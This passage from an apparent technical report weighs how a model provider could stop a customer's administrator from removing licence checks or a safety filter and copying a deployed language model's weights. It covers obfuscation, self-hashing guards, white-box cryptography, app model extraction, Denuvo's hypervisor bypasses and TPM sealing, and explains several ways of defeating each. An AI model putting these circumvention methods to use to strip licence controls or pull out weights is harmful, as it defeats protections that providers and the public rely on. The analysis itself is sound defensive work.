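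This is a factor of more than 10³⁵, but it applies to only one step. That step is no longer an obstacle to practical iO, but by their estimate the rest of the computation takes more than 10³³ times as long, which is still a very large obstacle. The security proof also uses newer assumptions than those of Jain and colleagues, including one introduced in the paper.

*The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about the same group's project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with current constructions can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB result. A circuit with four input bits has only sixteen possible inputs, so a person could write out all its outputs by hand in a minute.

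The project, Machina iO, belongs to PSE, a research programme of the Ethereum Foundation. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap lists obfuscation for at least 64 bits of input as an aim for 2026, and marked it 10% complete while the first quarter's work was under way. If a language model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 word pieces, each piece takes 17 bits, so a question of only four pieces would need 68 bits. The obfuscated program would also have to include, in some form, the 140 GB of weights in the bank's model, which is more than a trillion bits. These figures give no reason to expect that a provider could obfuscate a model of that size in the foreseeable future.

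### Counting uses and enforcing an expiry date

Even a perfect obfuscator could not enforce a limit of one million requests. The administrator can copy a file without understanding it, and restoring a snapshot from before the first request resets the program's count, just as it resets a licence counter.

Obfuscation does not make the server's clock trustworthy either. The provider could instead sign a dated message every day and build the program to answer only when it receives one from before the expiry date. But the customer could keep a message from March and give it to a fresh copy of the program in June, after the licence has expired.

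*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes how to limit the number of inputs on which a user can run a program. A one-time program lets its user compute a function on one input of their choice and reveals nothing else about the function. A k-time program allows k inputs. The paper points out that software alone can never enforce such a limit, because anyone can copy it and run it again, so the design adds a small piece of hardware.

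A one-time memory device holds two secret keys. The user sends it a 0 or a 1, and it returns the corresponding key and refuses all further requests, so the other key is lost for good. Goldwasser and colleagues need to assume only that the device doesn't leak memory it has never accessed, and that nobody can reset the single bit that records whether it has been used. They thought a full processor with physical shielding would be too complex to trust and too expensive for this purpose.

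The software part builds on Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, a method from 1986. The provider expresses the program as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the provider supplies a small encrypted table. One key from each of the gate's incoming wires unlocks a single entry, which contains the key for the correct output. A user who holds one key for each input wire can work through the circuit to the result, but learns nothing about the results for other inputs. If the input keys are in one-time memory devices, the user can obtain only one key per wire, and so can run the circuit on only one input. Copying the tables does not help, because the keys the user did not choose are gone. Goldwasser and colleagues add further measures against users who depart from the intended procedure.

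The hardware is simple, but nobody makes it, according to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post about later research on the same idea. The post says this is probably why one-time programs are not in use, and describes an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

The method would also require impractically large tables for a language model. The bank's model performs about 70 billion multiplications to produce one word. If each multiplication takes 250 gates and each garbled gate takes 32 bytes, the tables for a single word come to about 560 terabytes, or 4,000 times the size of the model. The provider would have to supply a new set for every word. A usage limit on a model this large needs either a hardware counter that the customer cannot reset or a provider that keeps the count on its own server.

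### What practical tools do

Commercial and free obfuscation tools apply transformations, usually several on top of one another, that make a program tedious to read. They aren't designed to meet either definition.

The simplest form of obfuscation is renaming. Someone who sees a variable called `licence_expiry` knows where to look, so the obfuscation tool changes the name to something like `a7`. The program's structure stays the same. Renaming matters most for languages such as Java and JavaScript, because programs written in them often reach the customer with their original names.

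Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a program runs its steps. Normally, the code's layout shows that the launcher reads the licence, then compares the date, then loads the model. Flattening cuts the program into blocks and places them side by side in one large loop. On each pass, a piece of code called a dispatcher uses a variable to select the next block. To recover the order, a reader has to work out how that variable changes.

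An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome is known when the obfuscation tool inserts it, but which a reader has to work out. For example, n(n + 1) is even for any whole number n, so the tool can insert a branch that runs only if the product is odd and fill it with plausible code. That code never runs, but the reader still has to consider it. Real tools use conditions that are harder to work out.

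Virtualisation goes further by inventing a set of processor instructions, translating part of the program into them, and adding an interpreter to run them. The interpreter's own dispatcher fetches each instruction and passes it to a short routine called a handler. An analyst who opens the program finds only the interpreter and a block of unfamiliar data, and must work out what the invented instructions do before reading the program. The tool can invent a different set for every customer, so work on one copy helps less with the next.

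These transformations protect a secret algorithm better than they protect a licence check. An attacker has to understand the algorithm to copy it, but removing the check only requires finding where the program acts on its result. Even if the code is unreadable, the customer can run it with a valid licence and with an expired one, then study only the parts where the two runs differ.

### Measuring the delay

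Researchers have no standard way to tell a provider how many weeks obfuscation will delay an attacker. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) states that there is no generally accepted method for evaluating a protection, because attackers can reach their goal in so many ways. Researchers discussed the problem at length at a 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. According to De Sutter and colleagues, the concern about poor evaluations then rested mostly on gut feeling and anecdote, so they systematically examined how researchers test their claims in papers on protection and code analysis.

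How well obfuscation resists one attack is a poor guide to how well it resists another. A transformation may defeat an automatic code analyser but barely slow a person using a debugger, or the reverse. A provider needs to know how much effort the easiest attack takes, but an experiment can only test the attacks its designers thought of.

Another problem is finding realistic attackers. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017) describes an experiment in which students attacked two C applications to evaluate VarMerge, a transformation that merges a program's variables. The experiment compared the original code with the transformed code. The students had some experience in modifying source code, but they were not professionals and had no financial reason to succeed, so the researchers had to motivate them in other ways. After the transformation, one application had 291 lines,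 and the other had a client of 84 lines and a server of 521.

This is a reasonable design for testing whether one transformation makes an attack harder, because the subjects attack both protected and unprotected code. The bank's provider can't use it to estimate how long a specialist would need. The students were probably slower than a specialist, which would make the estimate too high. But their programs were far smaller than most commercial software, and they worked on source code, where an attacker normally has only the compiled program. Those two differences would make the estimate too low, and the experiment doesn't measure the size of any of these effects.

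An estimate based on human attackers can also go out of date when tools improve. Improving them is lucrative because malware authors use the same transformations to hide what their programs do, as De Sutter and colleagues note, and every security company that analyses malware wants software that undoes obfuscation. The same software can help a customer remove a licence check.

Automated attacks on virtualisation predate the current interest in language models. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) cites a 2022 "chosen-instruction attack" against commercial virtualisation tools. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) cites two more recent systems that use language models: CASCADE, a JavaScript deobfuscator at Google, and ALFREDO, which uses a language model as an agent.

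Virtualisation is the hardest of the four transformations. Analysts usually have to run a virtualised program to understand it, because methods that only read the code struggle. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) describes a way to identify the parts of the interpreter without running the program. This was difficult because no large collection of labelled examples existed, and virtualised programs are often too long for a language model to process at once. The researchers built a system that produces labelled examples automatically, and used them to train a model based on BERT, a small kind of language model suited to classifying text. The model identified components such as dispatchers and handlers with 99.8% accuracy, even in programs that a compiler had optimised. The results can be drawn as a map of how the program runs,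 to guide an analyst.

The reported accuracy covers only the first stage of an attack on virtualised code, which is finding the dispatcher and the handlers. The analyst must still work out what each handler does and translate the hidden program back. Performance may also be worse on a protection tool that differs from those in the training examples. Still, virtualisation protects code by making an expert spend time on this sort of work, and a small model did part of it almost without error. A provider that relies on a delay of eight months should check that estimate every time such analysis tools improve, and it cannot easily strengthen the copies that customers already have.

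### Obfuscating the bank's launcher

If the provider applies all four transformations to the launcher on the bank's server, the licence check is hidden in an interpreter for an invented processor, among branches that never run. The administrator can bypass the check without understanding any of this code, because the 140 GB weights file is still on the disk and other software can load it. The obfuscation therefore costs the provider money without delaying this attack.

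The provider could encrypt the weights and hide the key inside the obfuscated launcher. White-box cryptography tries to protect a key in this situation, where the attacker can read the code that contains it. Encryption prevents the administrator from copying usable weights directly from disk, but the administrator can still copy the decrypted weights from memory without finding the key or understanding the launcher's code.

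Obfuscating the weights themselves does not stop a customer from bypassing the filter if the obfuscated model works without it, because that model is as useful to the customer as the original. For example, the neurons within a layer have no natural order, so the provider can shuffle them and adjust the next layer to match. The file then looks quite different, but the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding, and the customer can use the model without restoring the original order.

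To prevent this, the provider must make the obfuscated weights useless without a step that the customer cannot perform. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) analyses schemes in which a TEE performs that step. The GPU, which is fast but unprotected, multiplies with disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result. In a simple example, the provider shuffles the columns of a weight matrix W and stores the correct order in the TEE. The GPU does nearly all the computation by multiplying its input X by the shuffled matrix, and the TEE then puts the resulting numbers back in order.

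The study proves that a provider can combine several such disguises. If one step shuffles the columns and another rescales them, the TEE can undo the two in reverse order and obtain the exact result. Each disguise adds some computation in the TEE, but the total remains negligible next to the multiplication of X by W as long as the provider does not combine too many. Under certain conditions, the combination is also no easier to break than its parts.

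That last property gives no assurance that any of the parts is hard to break. The need for speed also limits the choice to disguises that the TEE can remove with very little computation. Shuffling columns is among the quickest to undo, but it leaves every number of the original matrix in the file. If the provider had adapted its model from one with published weights, the bank's administrator might recover the order by matching each shuffled column to the most similar published one. The scheme fails completely if the administrator can read the stored order out of the TEE.

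## Self-checking code and the record of commercial protection

Obfuscation makes a program hard to read, but the customer can still edit it. *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* (Bryant, Atallah and Stytz, 2004) explains that cracking software usually means disabling the features that enforce the seller's policies. Tamper resistance is meant to make a program fail, or report the change, when somebody has modified it. In one approach, the program checks its own code. A related technique, white-box cryptography, is meant to hide a decryption key inside code that the attacker can read. Attackers have worked on both for more than twenty years, and PC games and mobile apps provide a record of how long commercial protection lasts.

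### How a program checks itself

A computer stores a program's instructions as numbers, so a program can compute a hash of its own instructions while it runs and compare the result with a value the developer recorded. If the bank's administrator has edited the licence check, the hash will not match and the launcher can refuse to load the model.

But the comparison is also code, and the administrator can delete it. Chang and Atallah (2001) criticise protections with a single point of failure like this in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*. They propose a network of small pieces of code, called guards, that check the program and one another. A patent, *Guards for application in software tamperproofing*, describes a network in which each guard is verified by at least one other.

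Suppose the bank's launcher has three guards:

| Guard | What it hashes |
|---|---|
| A | The licence check and guard C |
| B | Guard A |
| C | Guard B |

An administrator who edits the licence check must also disable check A, which would otherwise detect the edit. Check B would detect the change to A, and check C would detect the change to B, so the administrator must make four edits instead of one.

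The administrator also has to make all four edits at once, because the guards form a ring and any single edit sets off at least one of them. If A did not hash C, the administrator could disable C first without setting off any guard, run the launcher to confirm that it still worked, and then remove B, A and the licence check in the same way.

In a ring where A contains the expected hash of C, C contains that of B, and B contains that of A, the developer cannot calculate any of the three first. Horne, Matheson and colleagues solved this in 2001 by putting a spare number in each piece of code and choosing it so that the whole piece hashes to a fixed value. In a simplified example, the hash is the last two digits of the sum. A piece of code consisting of 12, 45 and 30 adds up to 87, so the developer adds a spare 13 to make 100, and the hash is 00. Each guard then only has to test for 00. If the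 administrator changes 45 to 46, the hash becomes 01.

An administrator who found the spare number could lower it to 12 and get 00 again. Real schemes use more complicated hashes, but the program still contains everything needed to compute them, so the schemes depend on the attacker not finding or understanding the guards.

Stopping the program as soon as a guard detects a change would show the attacker where that guard is. Designers therefore often delay the reaction, or have the guard restore the original code from a hidden copy. Chang and Atallah also built a system that places guards automatically, so a developer can use far more of them than anyone would want to place by hand. If the guards resemble one another, however, an attacker can automate the search for them.

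A guard still only returns a yes-or-no result. The developer could remove the comparison by using the hash of the licence check as the key that decrypts the next part of the launcher, so that any edit to the check makes decryption fail. The key is still not secret from the customer, who can compute it from their unedited copy of the launcher.

### Reading one copy and running another

Guards read the program's code as data, while the processor fetches the code to execute it. Self-hashing depends on both operations reaching the same copy.

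Wurster, Van Oorschot and Somayaji (2004), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, showed that an attacker can defeat self-checking code without disabling its guards, the routines that hash the program's code to detect changes. The operating system controls how the processor translates a program's memory addresses into physical locations. On common processors, including the UltraSparc and x86 families, this translation can differ for reading and executing. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore have the guards read an untouched copy of the program while the processor executes an altered one, so every guard computes the correct hash and misses the change.

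The attack works equally well however many guards there are, because the attacker doesn't have to find any of them. Wurster and colleagues point out that it applies to both Chang and Atallah's scheme and the one by Horne and colleagues. It requires control of the operating system, which the bank's administrator already has.

In 2005, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger proposed a countermeasure in which the program rewrites one of its own instructions while running and then executes it. If writing and executing use different copies of the code, the old instruction runs, and the result reveals the split. Another approach, oblivious hashing, computes a hash from the values the program produces as it runs, so it does not depend on reading the code.

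Both defences make this attack harder. But the customer can respond by controlling more of the machine, for instance by running the whole operating system on a hypervisor that alters the results of selected instructions. The launcher makes all its measurements, including those of its own code, through hardware and software that the customer controls.

### Hiding a key in software

If the launcher must work offline, the key that decrypts the weights has to be on the server. A white-box design must keep that key hidden even from an attacker who watches the program use it.

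In 2002, Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot published the first design for hiding the key in software that runs AES, the most widely used encryption standard. They replaced the steps of the calculation with lookup tables that already include the key. A plain table would reveal its part of the key, because the rest of AES is public and an attacker could try all 256 possible values of each key byte. So they disguised the output of each table and had the next table remove the disguise.

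Suppose a much simpler cipher adds the secret number 3 and then the secret number 4. The developer picks a random number, say 5, to disguise them. The first table adds 3 + 5 = 8, and the second subtracts the 5 and adds 4, for a net change of −1. Together the tables still add 7, but neither 3 nor 4 appears in them. The AES design uses random rearrangements of the possible values instead of additions, and its tables take up about 770 KB.

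Two years later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi recovered the key from such tables in about a billion (2³⁰) steps, a small amount of work for an ordinary computer. Each table reveals almost nothing on its own, so they analysed groups of tables that together perform one round of AES. The disguises inside each group cancel out.

That attack required a detailed understanding of the design, so a vendor could hope to prevent it by keeping the design secret. In 2016, Bos, Hubain and colleagues made secrecy much less useful with an attack that requires very little understanding of how the program works. They adapted it from an attack on smart cards in which attackers measure the card's use of electricity. They recorded the memory that a white-box program used while it encrypted many known inputs. For each possible value of one key byte, they predicted part of the calculation and tested whether anything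 in the recordings matched the prediction. AES with a 128-bit key has 16 key bytes, so testing each byte separately takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

The WhibOx contests have since tested new designs in public. Designers submit programs containing a secret key, and anyone can try to extract it. In 2017, attackers broke all 94 submitted AES programs, the last of them after 28 days. Three of the 27 programs submitted in 2019 were still unbroken when the contest ended, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke them in 2020. The 2021 contest tested implementations of a digital signature scheme, and attackers broke every entry within two days.

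These results may underestimate how long a commercial product would last, because the contests publish the source code and limit a program's size and running time. A vendor can also add obfuscation and change the key with every release. But these measures only delay an attacker, and the contests provide no evidence that anyone can build a white-box program whose key stays hidden for years.

Even a perfectly hidden key would give the bank's provider little protection, because the administrator can copy the white-box program along with the encrypted weights and use it to decrypt them without learning the key. Tying the program to one machine only adds another check for the administrator to remove.

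### Models inside mobile apps

Many mobile apps contain small AI models that run on the phone, for tasks such as recognising a face or reading a bank card. Their developers have the same problem as the bank's provider, on a much larger scale.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured how well app developers protected their machine-learning models. The researchers collected 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anyone could copy them from the app's installation file. Even where developers had encrypted or otherwise protected the model, the researchers extracted it in 66% of cases using simple techniques for examining a running app. Most of the extracted models were commercial products.

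In 2024, Ren, Zuo and colleagues described *DeMistify*, a tool that automated more of the work. It finds the model in an app, identifies the code that uses it, and generates scripts to run the model for the attacker's purposes. They tried it on 1,511 popular apps and succeeded with 1,250, or 83%. An attacker doesn't always need to recover the weights in a usable format, because the app's own code can decrypt them and do the arithmetic.

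The two percentages show that protection in commercial apps was often weak or missing. They measure different things, so they do not show that protection got worse between 2021 and 2024. They are less informative about the best protection available, because a developer may decide that a small face-detection model isn't worth defending. The provider of a large language model has more reason to protect it.

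### Denuvo's record on PC games

Game publishers pay for strong protection, and the public can see exactly when it fails. The dominant product is Denuvo, from Irdeto, which also advertises protection for AI models. According to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*, Denuvo first appeared in 2014 to protect the football game FIFA 15.

Denuvo combines many checks with a licence tied to the player's computer. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* distinguishes two ways to defeat it. A crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection. A bypass leaves the game mostly intact and adds something outside it that makes the checks pass.

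Cracking Denuvo could take months of skilled work, and few people did it, so for much of the past decade publishers got the delay they wanted. In early 2026, however, a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of the game's release. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* explains that the new method runs a hypervisor underneath Windows to intercept some of the instructions Denuvo uses for its checks and return false data. As in the 2004 attack on self-hashing, the attacker leaves the checks alone and controls the data they read.

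The same method soon worked on other new games and on older ones that had resisted cracking. According to Maruccia, every known PC game with Denuvo could then be cracked or bypassed, except some virtual-reality titles. At first, users of the bypass had to switch off major Windows security features and trust an anonymous group's software with complete control of their computers. TorrentFreak reports that later versions removed some of these requirements.

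Full cracks also came faster. Flores reports in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates* that an anonymous cracker known as voices38 completely removed Denuvo from *Resident Evil Requiem* 41 days after launch. Notebookcheck lists six older games that pirates cracked on 5 and 6 September, including *Mortal Kombat 1* from 2023. A second cracker was responsible for one of them, whereas pirates had previously relied almost entirely on voices38.

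Irdeto's countermeasures delayed attackers for a time. In October 2026, an updated version of Denuvo in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* initially withstood the usual bypass. But an improved bypass appeared by the end of the month, and reports of a full crack followed in November, according to GSMinfo's *Microsoft готує новий захист Windows 11*. Also in November, voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after the game's release, as eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports.

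Stricter checks can make things worse for paying customers. Tom's Hardware lists activation limits and online validation that could make games unplayable if the servers disappear. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* mentions reports that some games might require an online check every 14 days. A bank with an air-gapped server could not accept online checks.

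Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) announced a way to verify a computer's security settings. According to Fakti.bg's *Apps and games may refuse to launch when security is insufficient*, Windows tests whether eight protections are active, including several that the hypervisor method originally required users to turn off. A program can request either a simple status or a cryptographic token backed by the computer's hardware, which the software company can verify on its own server. The token is much harder to forge than a response from the operating system. Wide release is due in 2027, and Denuvo has not said that it will use the feature.

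### What a delay is worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much money publishers earn because Denuvo delays cracks. He studied 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he estimated how far sales fell after a crack appeared from other data. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he used the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games only, combined it with the average number of active players.

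A game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at 5% for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. KitGuru puts the average weekly loss at about 19%, while heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

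Reviews and player counts are imperfect evidence of sales, and the study covers the years before the hypervisor bypasses. Maruccia reports in *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack* that the game sold five million copies in five days, although a bypass appeared within hours. That does not refute Volckmann, since the game might have sold more without the bypass. Many buyers may also have been unwilling to weaken their computer's security to use the bypass, and others play on consoles.

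Still, the pattern makes sense, because games earn most of their money soon after release. If piracy takes a fixed share of each week's sales, the total loss is that share multiplied by the revenue still to come when the protection fails. In this simple model, the fall from 20% to 5% means about a quarter of a game's revenue was still to come after six weeks. By week twelve, little revenue was left to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann therefore saw little justification for keeping Denuvo for more than three months.

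A model that customers rent at a steady monthly price is different. Suppose the provider replaces the model every 26 weeks and earns the same amount from it each week:

| When the protection fails | Game: share of the maximum loss | Model: share of the maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 100% | 100% |
| After 6 weeks | 25% | 77% |
| After 12 weeks | Almost none | 54% |

The game figures come from Volckmann's estimates, and the model figures are (26 − 6)/26 and (26 − 12)/26. A six-week delay prevents three quarters of a game publisher's loss from piracy, but less than a quarter of this provider's loss. To match Denuvo's benefit, the provider would need protection that lasts almost as long as the model stays on sale.

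Charging a year in advance can matter more than the delay, because the provider already has the money when someone removes the licence check. The bank could exceed its usage limits or keep running the old model after the year ends, but it would still have to pay for the next version.

For a safety filter, a delay helps only if other people use the time to reduce the danger. Otherwise, it just postpones the harm. For example, if the filter stops the model from finding security flaws for an attacker, a few months may give software companies time to find and fix many of those flaws.

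Any plan that depends on a delay also needs a reliable estimate of its length. Volckmann found no characteristic of a game, such as its price or ratings, that explained how quickly somebody cracked it. The hypervisor method then shortened the delay from weeks or months to hours for many games at once, without any change to the games or their protection.

### Whether one break serves everyone

Denuvo has to withstand the most skilled person who cares to attack it, because everyone else can download that person's crack. If cracking a game takes 1,000 hours and 100,000 people use the crack, the work comes to 36 seconds per user, and most of those users could never have cracked the game themselves.

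An on-premises AI model may have only 20 customers, all with signed contracts, so they have much less reason to share a crack. A bank that removed its own licence check would gain nothing by telling 19 competitors how to do it, and would risk being caught. If the provider obfuscates each customer's launcher differently, each customer would also have to spend the 1,000 hours again, which could cost more than the licence.

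It is also far easier to identify a customer than a game cracker, so the bank's provider would know from the start whom to sue. Denuvo is suing voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), but first has to find out who that is. Valve, which runs Steam, handed over data on seven users, according to Andrienko's *Court Allows Denuvo to Obtain Steam User Data*. Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026) reports that the search had still failed by 28 November 2026 and that Denuvo planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next. The lawsuit may still have discouraged others. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind the hypervisor bypasses shut down after a member cited legal action as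 a concern.

Having few customers helps less when the protection is a standard product. If many AI companies buy the same launcher, an attacker who learns to defeat it can use the same method against all of them. Separate builds would not necessarily prevent this, since the hypervisor method worked on many games without a new analysis of each one's code.

Members of the general public may also try to get around licence checks designed for companies. Microsoft's Key Management Service lets a large organisation activate Windows on all its computers, and pirates have long exploited it. TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* (2026) reports that Microsoft is adding a check based on the computer's security chip. Windows has a huge number of potential users outside those organisations, and a powerful language model might too.

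If just one of the provider's 20 customers, or an intruder with one administrator's password, leaked the decrypted weights, those outsiders could use them without cracking the launcher. A pirated game needs its own code to run, so someone has to get past the checks in that code, but the weights can be run with other software. Giving every customer a different launcher would not prevent such a leak.

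## Secure boot, measured boot and boot-time licence checks

The hypervisor attacks on Denuvo worked because the attacker's software started before the game and controlled what the game's checks could read. Boot protections are meant to start before any such software. They begin with a small program that the customer cannot change, then check or record each program that starts after it, up to and including the launcher.

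Suppose the bank's administrator replaces the launcher with a version that has no licence check. What happens next depends on which protection the server has:

- Secure boot refuses to run software without an approved signature, so the altered launcher does not start.
- Measured boot records a hash of each component but stops nothing. The altered launcher starts, and the record contains a different hash.
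- Sealing ties a key to that record. The altered launcher starts but cannot get the key that decrypts the weights.

### Starting the bank's server

The administrator must not be able to edit the record, so the server keeps it in its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that also stores keys. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, explain how this works. A TPM has several registers that each hold one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement:

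new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The register goes back to zero only when the TPM resets, which normally happens when the machine restarts.

PCs spread the record over several registers, but one is enough to show a start-up:

1. The power comes on and the register is at zero. A small built-in program hashes the firmware, extends the register with the result, and runs the firmware.
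2. The firmware hashes the boot loader (the program that loads the operating system), extends the register and runs the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the launcher.
4. The launcher asks the TPM for the key to the weights. The TPM compares the register with a value stored alongside the sealed key, and releases the key only if the two match.
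5. The launcher checks the licence, decrypts the weights, and loads the filter and the model.

Each component's hash goes into the register before the component runs, so an altered boot loader cannot keep its own hash out. It could report false hashes for whatever it loads next, but the register would already differ from the expected value. Nothing measures the built-in program that runs first, called the root of trust, so everyone has to assume that it records hashes correctly.

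A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect of one change. Instead of hashing, it triples the old value, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Component | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Firmware | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Boot loader | 48 | 11 | 49 | 12 |
| Operating system | 35 | 68 | 35 | 71 |
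| Launcher | 62 | **66** | 62 | **75** |

The provider has sealed the key to the value 66. The altered boot loader makes the register end at 75, even though the operating system and launcher are approved, so the TPM withholds the key. In the toy version, the administrator could get back to 66 by writing a launcher whose measurement was 53. With SHA-256, finding such a launcher would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

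Sealing makes the launcher's licence check much harder to remove. The check still only returns yes or no, but removing it changes the launcher's hash, so the TPM does not release the key. The register contains no date, so the TPM would release the key to the approved launcher even after the licence had expired. The launcher therefore has to check the licence before it loads the model. A TPM can also provide a monotonic counter for the limit of one million requests, and restoring an earlier snapshot does not roll the counter back.

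Sealing does not stop anyone from copying the decrypted weights out of ordinary memory. If the approved operating system lets the bank's administrator log in with full control, the administrator can copy the weights even though every measurement is correct. The provider therefore has to seal the key to an operating system that gives nobody at the bank this level of control, which is a lot to ask of the bank because it owns the server.

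Legitimate firmware updates also change the hash, so the registers no longer match. Jacob and colleagues explain that BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, asks for a recovery key when this happens. That works for someone protecting their own laptop, but a provider that gave the bank a recovery key would be giving it the weights. The provider instead has to seal the decryption key again for each approved update, and an unplanned firmware repair could leave the bank without a model until the provider does this.

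### Who holds the signing keys

On an ordinary server, the owner can usually switch secure boot off in the firmware settings or add its own keys to the approved list. This is reasonable when the purpose is to protect the owner from malicious software. But it also lets the bank's administrator approve the bank's own key, sign a launcher that has no licence check, and start it with secure boot still on.

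Signing the altered launcher does not let the bank unseal the key, because the TPM compares hashes and the launcher's hash is still wrong. Sealing can therefore withhold the weights even on a server whose owner controls secure boot, which secure boot alone cannot do.

The maker of a locked appliance holds the signing keys. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, trace the chain of boot checks in Tesla's infotainment computer, which runs on an AMD processor. Permanent memory inside the processor holds the hash of AMD's root key. That key verifies AMD's boot loader, and further checks cover Tesla's firmware, its operating-system loader, the Linux kernel and the files on the disk. The car's owner can write anything to the disk but doesn't have the keys to sign it.

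| What the bank's administrator tries | Ordinary server, secure boot only | Ordinary server, sealed key | Locked appliance, sealed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a launcher with no licence check | It runs and loads the model | It runs but gets no key | It does not start |
| Read the disk in another computer | The weights are readable | The weights are encrypted | The weights are encrypted |
| Copy the weights from memory after an approved start | Possible | Possible if the approved system allows full control | Requires a flaw in the software or an attack on the hardware |

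A locked appliance could also record attempts to bypass its lock. *Breaking Samsungs Root Of Trust* (Chao, 2020) describes a fuse in Samsung phones that permanently blows when someone tries to start custom software. A provider's technician could check a similar fuse in the bank's server at the next visit. Detecting attempts this way might deter a customer who could lose its contract.

In exchange, the bank cannot install its own monitoring software on the appliance or fix a security flaw before the maker signs a repair. If the maker goes out of business, there may be nobody who can sign one. Unless the provider builds the appliance itself, it also has to trust the maker, because whoever holds the signing keys can approve a launcher that omits the checks.

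### What a check at start-up misses

When it started up, the first PlayStation checked that the disc was genuine. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo describe how players got past this by swapping the disc afterwards, and conclude that a console should keep checking the disc while it runs. Any boot-time check leaves the same gap between check and use, in which someone could swap what was checked.

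Tesla's computer closes part of this gap with a Linux feature called dm-verity. As Werling and colleagues explain, it hashes each disk block when the computer reads it into memory. The hashes form a tree, in which each hash covers several below it, so the single hash at the top can verify the whole file system. A file altered after start-up fails the check the next time the computer reads it from the disk. But dm-verity checks only what comes from the disk, so it does not detect a program that someone has already taken over in memory.

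Checking a signature also doesn't reveal whether the signed software has flaws. According to Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026), Sony released a PlayStation 5 update in October that closed a known way to run pirated games. On 19 October, a developer published a video that appeared to show control of the updated console's kernel, the core of its operating system. Sony had not confirmed this, and running pirated games would still require a break in the hypervisor underneath. If the video is genuine, the developer took control of a console that had started correctly with Sony's own signed software.

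An owner who knows of a flaw in one software version will want to keep that version. *Grand Theft Auto VI* reportedly requires the newest PlayStation firmware, so players have to give up older, vulnerable firmware to play it. A model provider could similarly require an update by sealing the key for each new model to the newest launcher, but the customer would still have the old model and the flawed launcher.

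The licence can expire without any change to the software. If the bank starts its server on 2 January and the licence expires on 31 March, a launcher that checks the licence only at start-up will keep serving the model until the next restart, which may be months away.

The launcher therefore has to repeat the check. If it checks every hour, the bank can keep using the model for up to an hour after the licence expires. It could also check before every request. Verifying a signature takes well under a millisecond, and the model takes seconds to write an answer, so the added delay is negligible as long as the licence is on the server. When the check fails, the launcher should refuse the request and erase the weights from the GPUs.

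Asking an outside service before every request is riskier for the customer. In July 2026, many Xbox players could not sign in or start games they owned. Indy100's *XBOX Project Helix LIVE* quotes Xbox's technology chief, Scott Van Vliet, as saying that a licensing service outside Xbox had failed and taken down the checks that depend on it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage* (2026) notes that even games on disc stopped working, although the disc carries its own encrypted licence and should play offline. HotHardware's *Major Xbox Bug Fix Rolling Out This Week After Outage Chaos* reports that a bug in the console's software made the failure worse. Microsoft decided to run the licensing service itself and made a software update compulsory by 17 August.

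A bank would find it hard to accept 16 hours without its model. A 30-day lease with weekly renewal avoids most of this risk, because the launcher can check the lease on the server before every request without contacting the provider.

Frequent checks by the launcher deal with a lapsed licence, but they do little about a compromised machine, because someone who has taken over the running operating system can alter the launcher in memory.

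### The Xbox One

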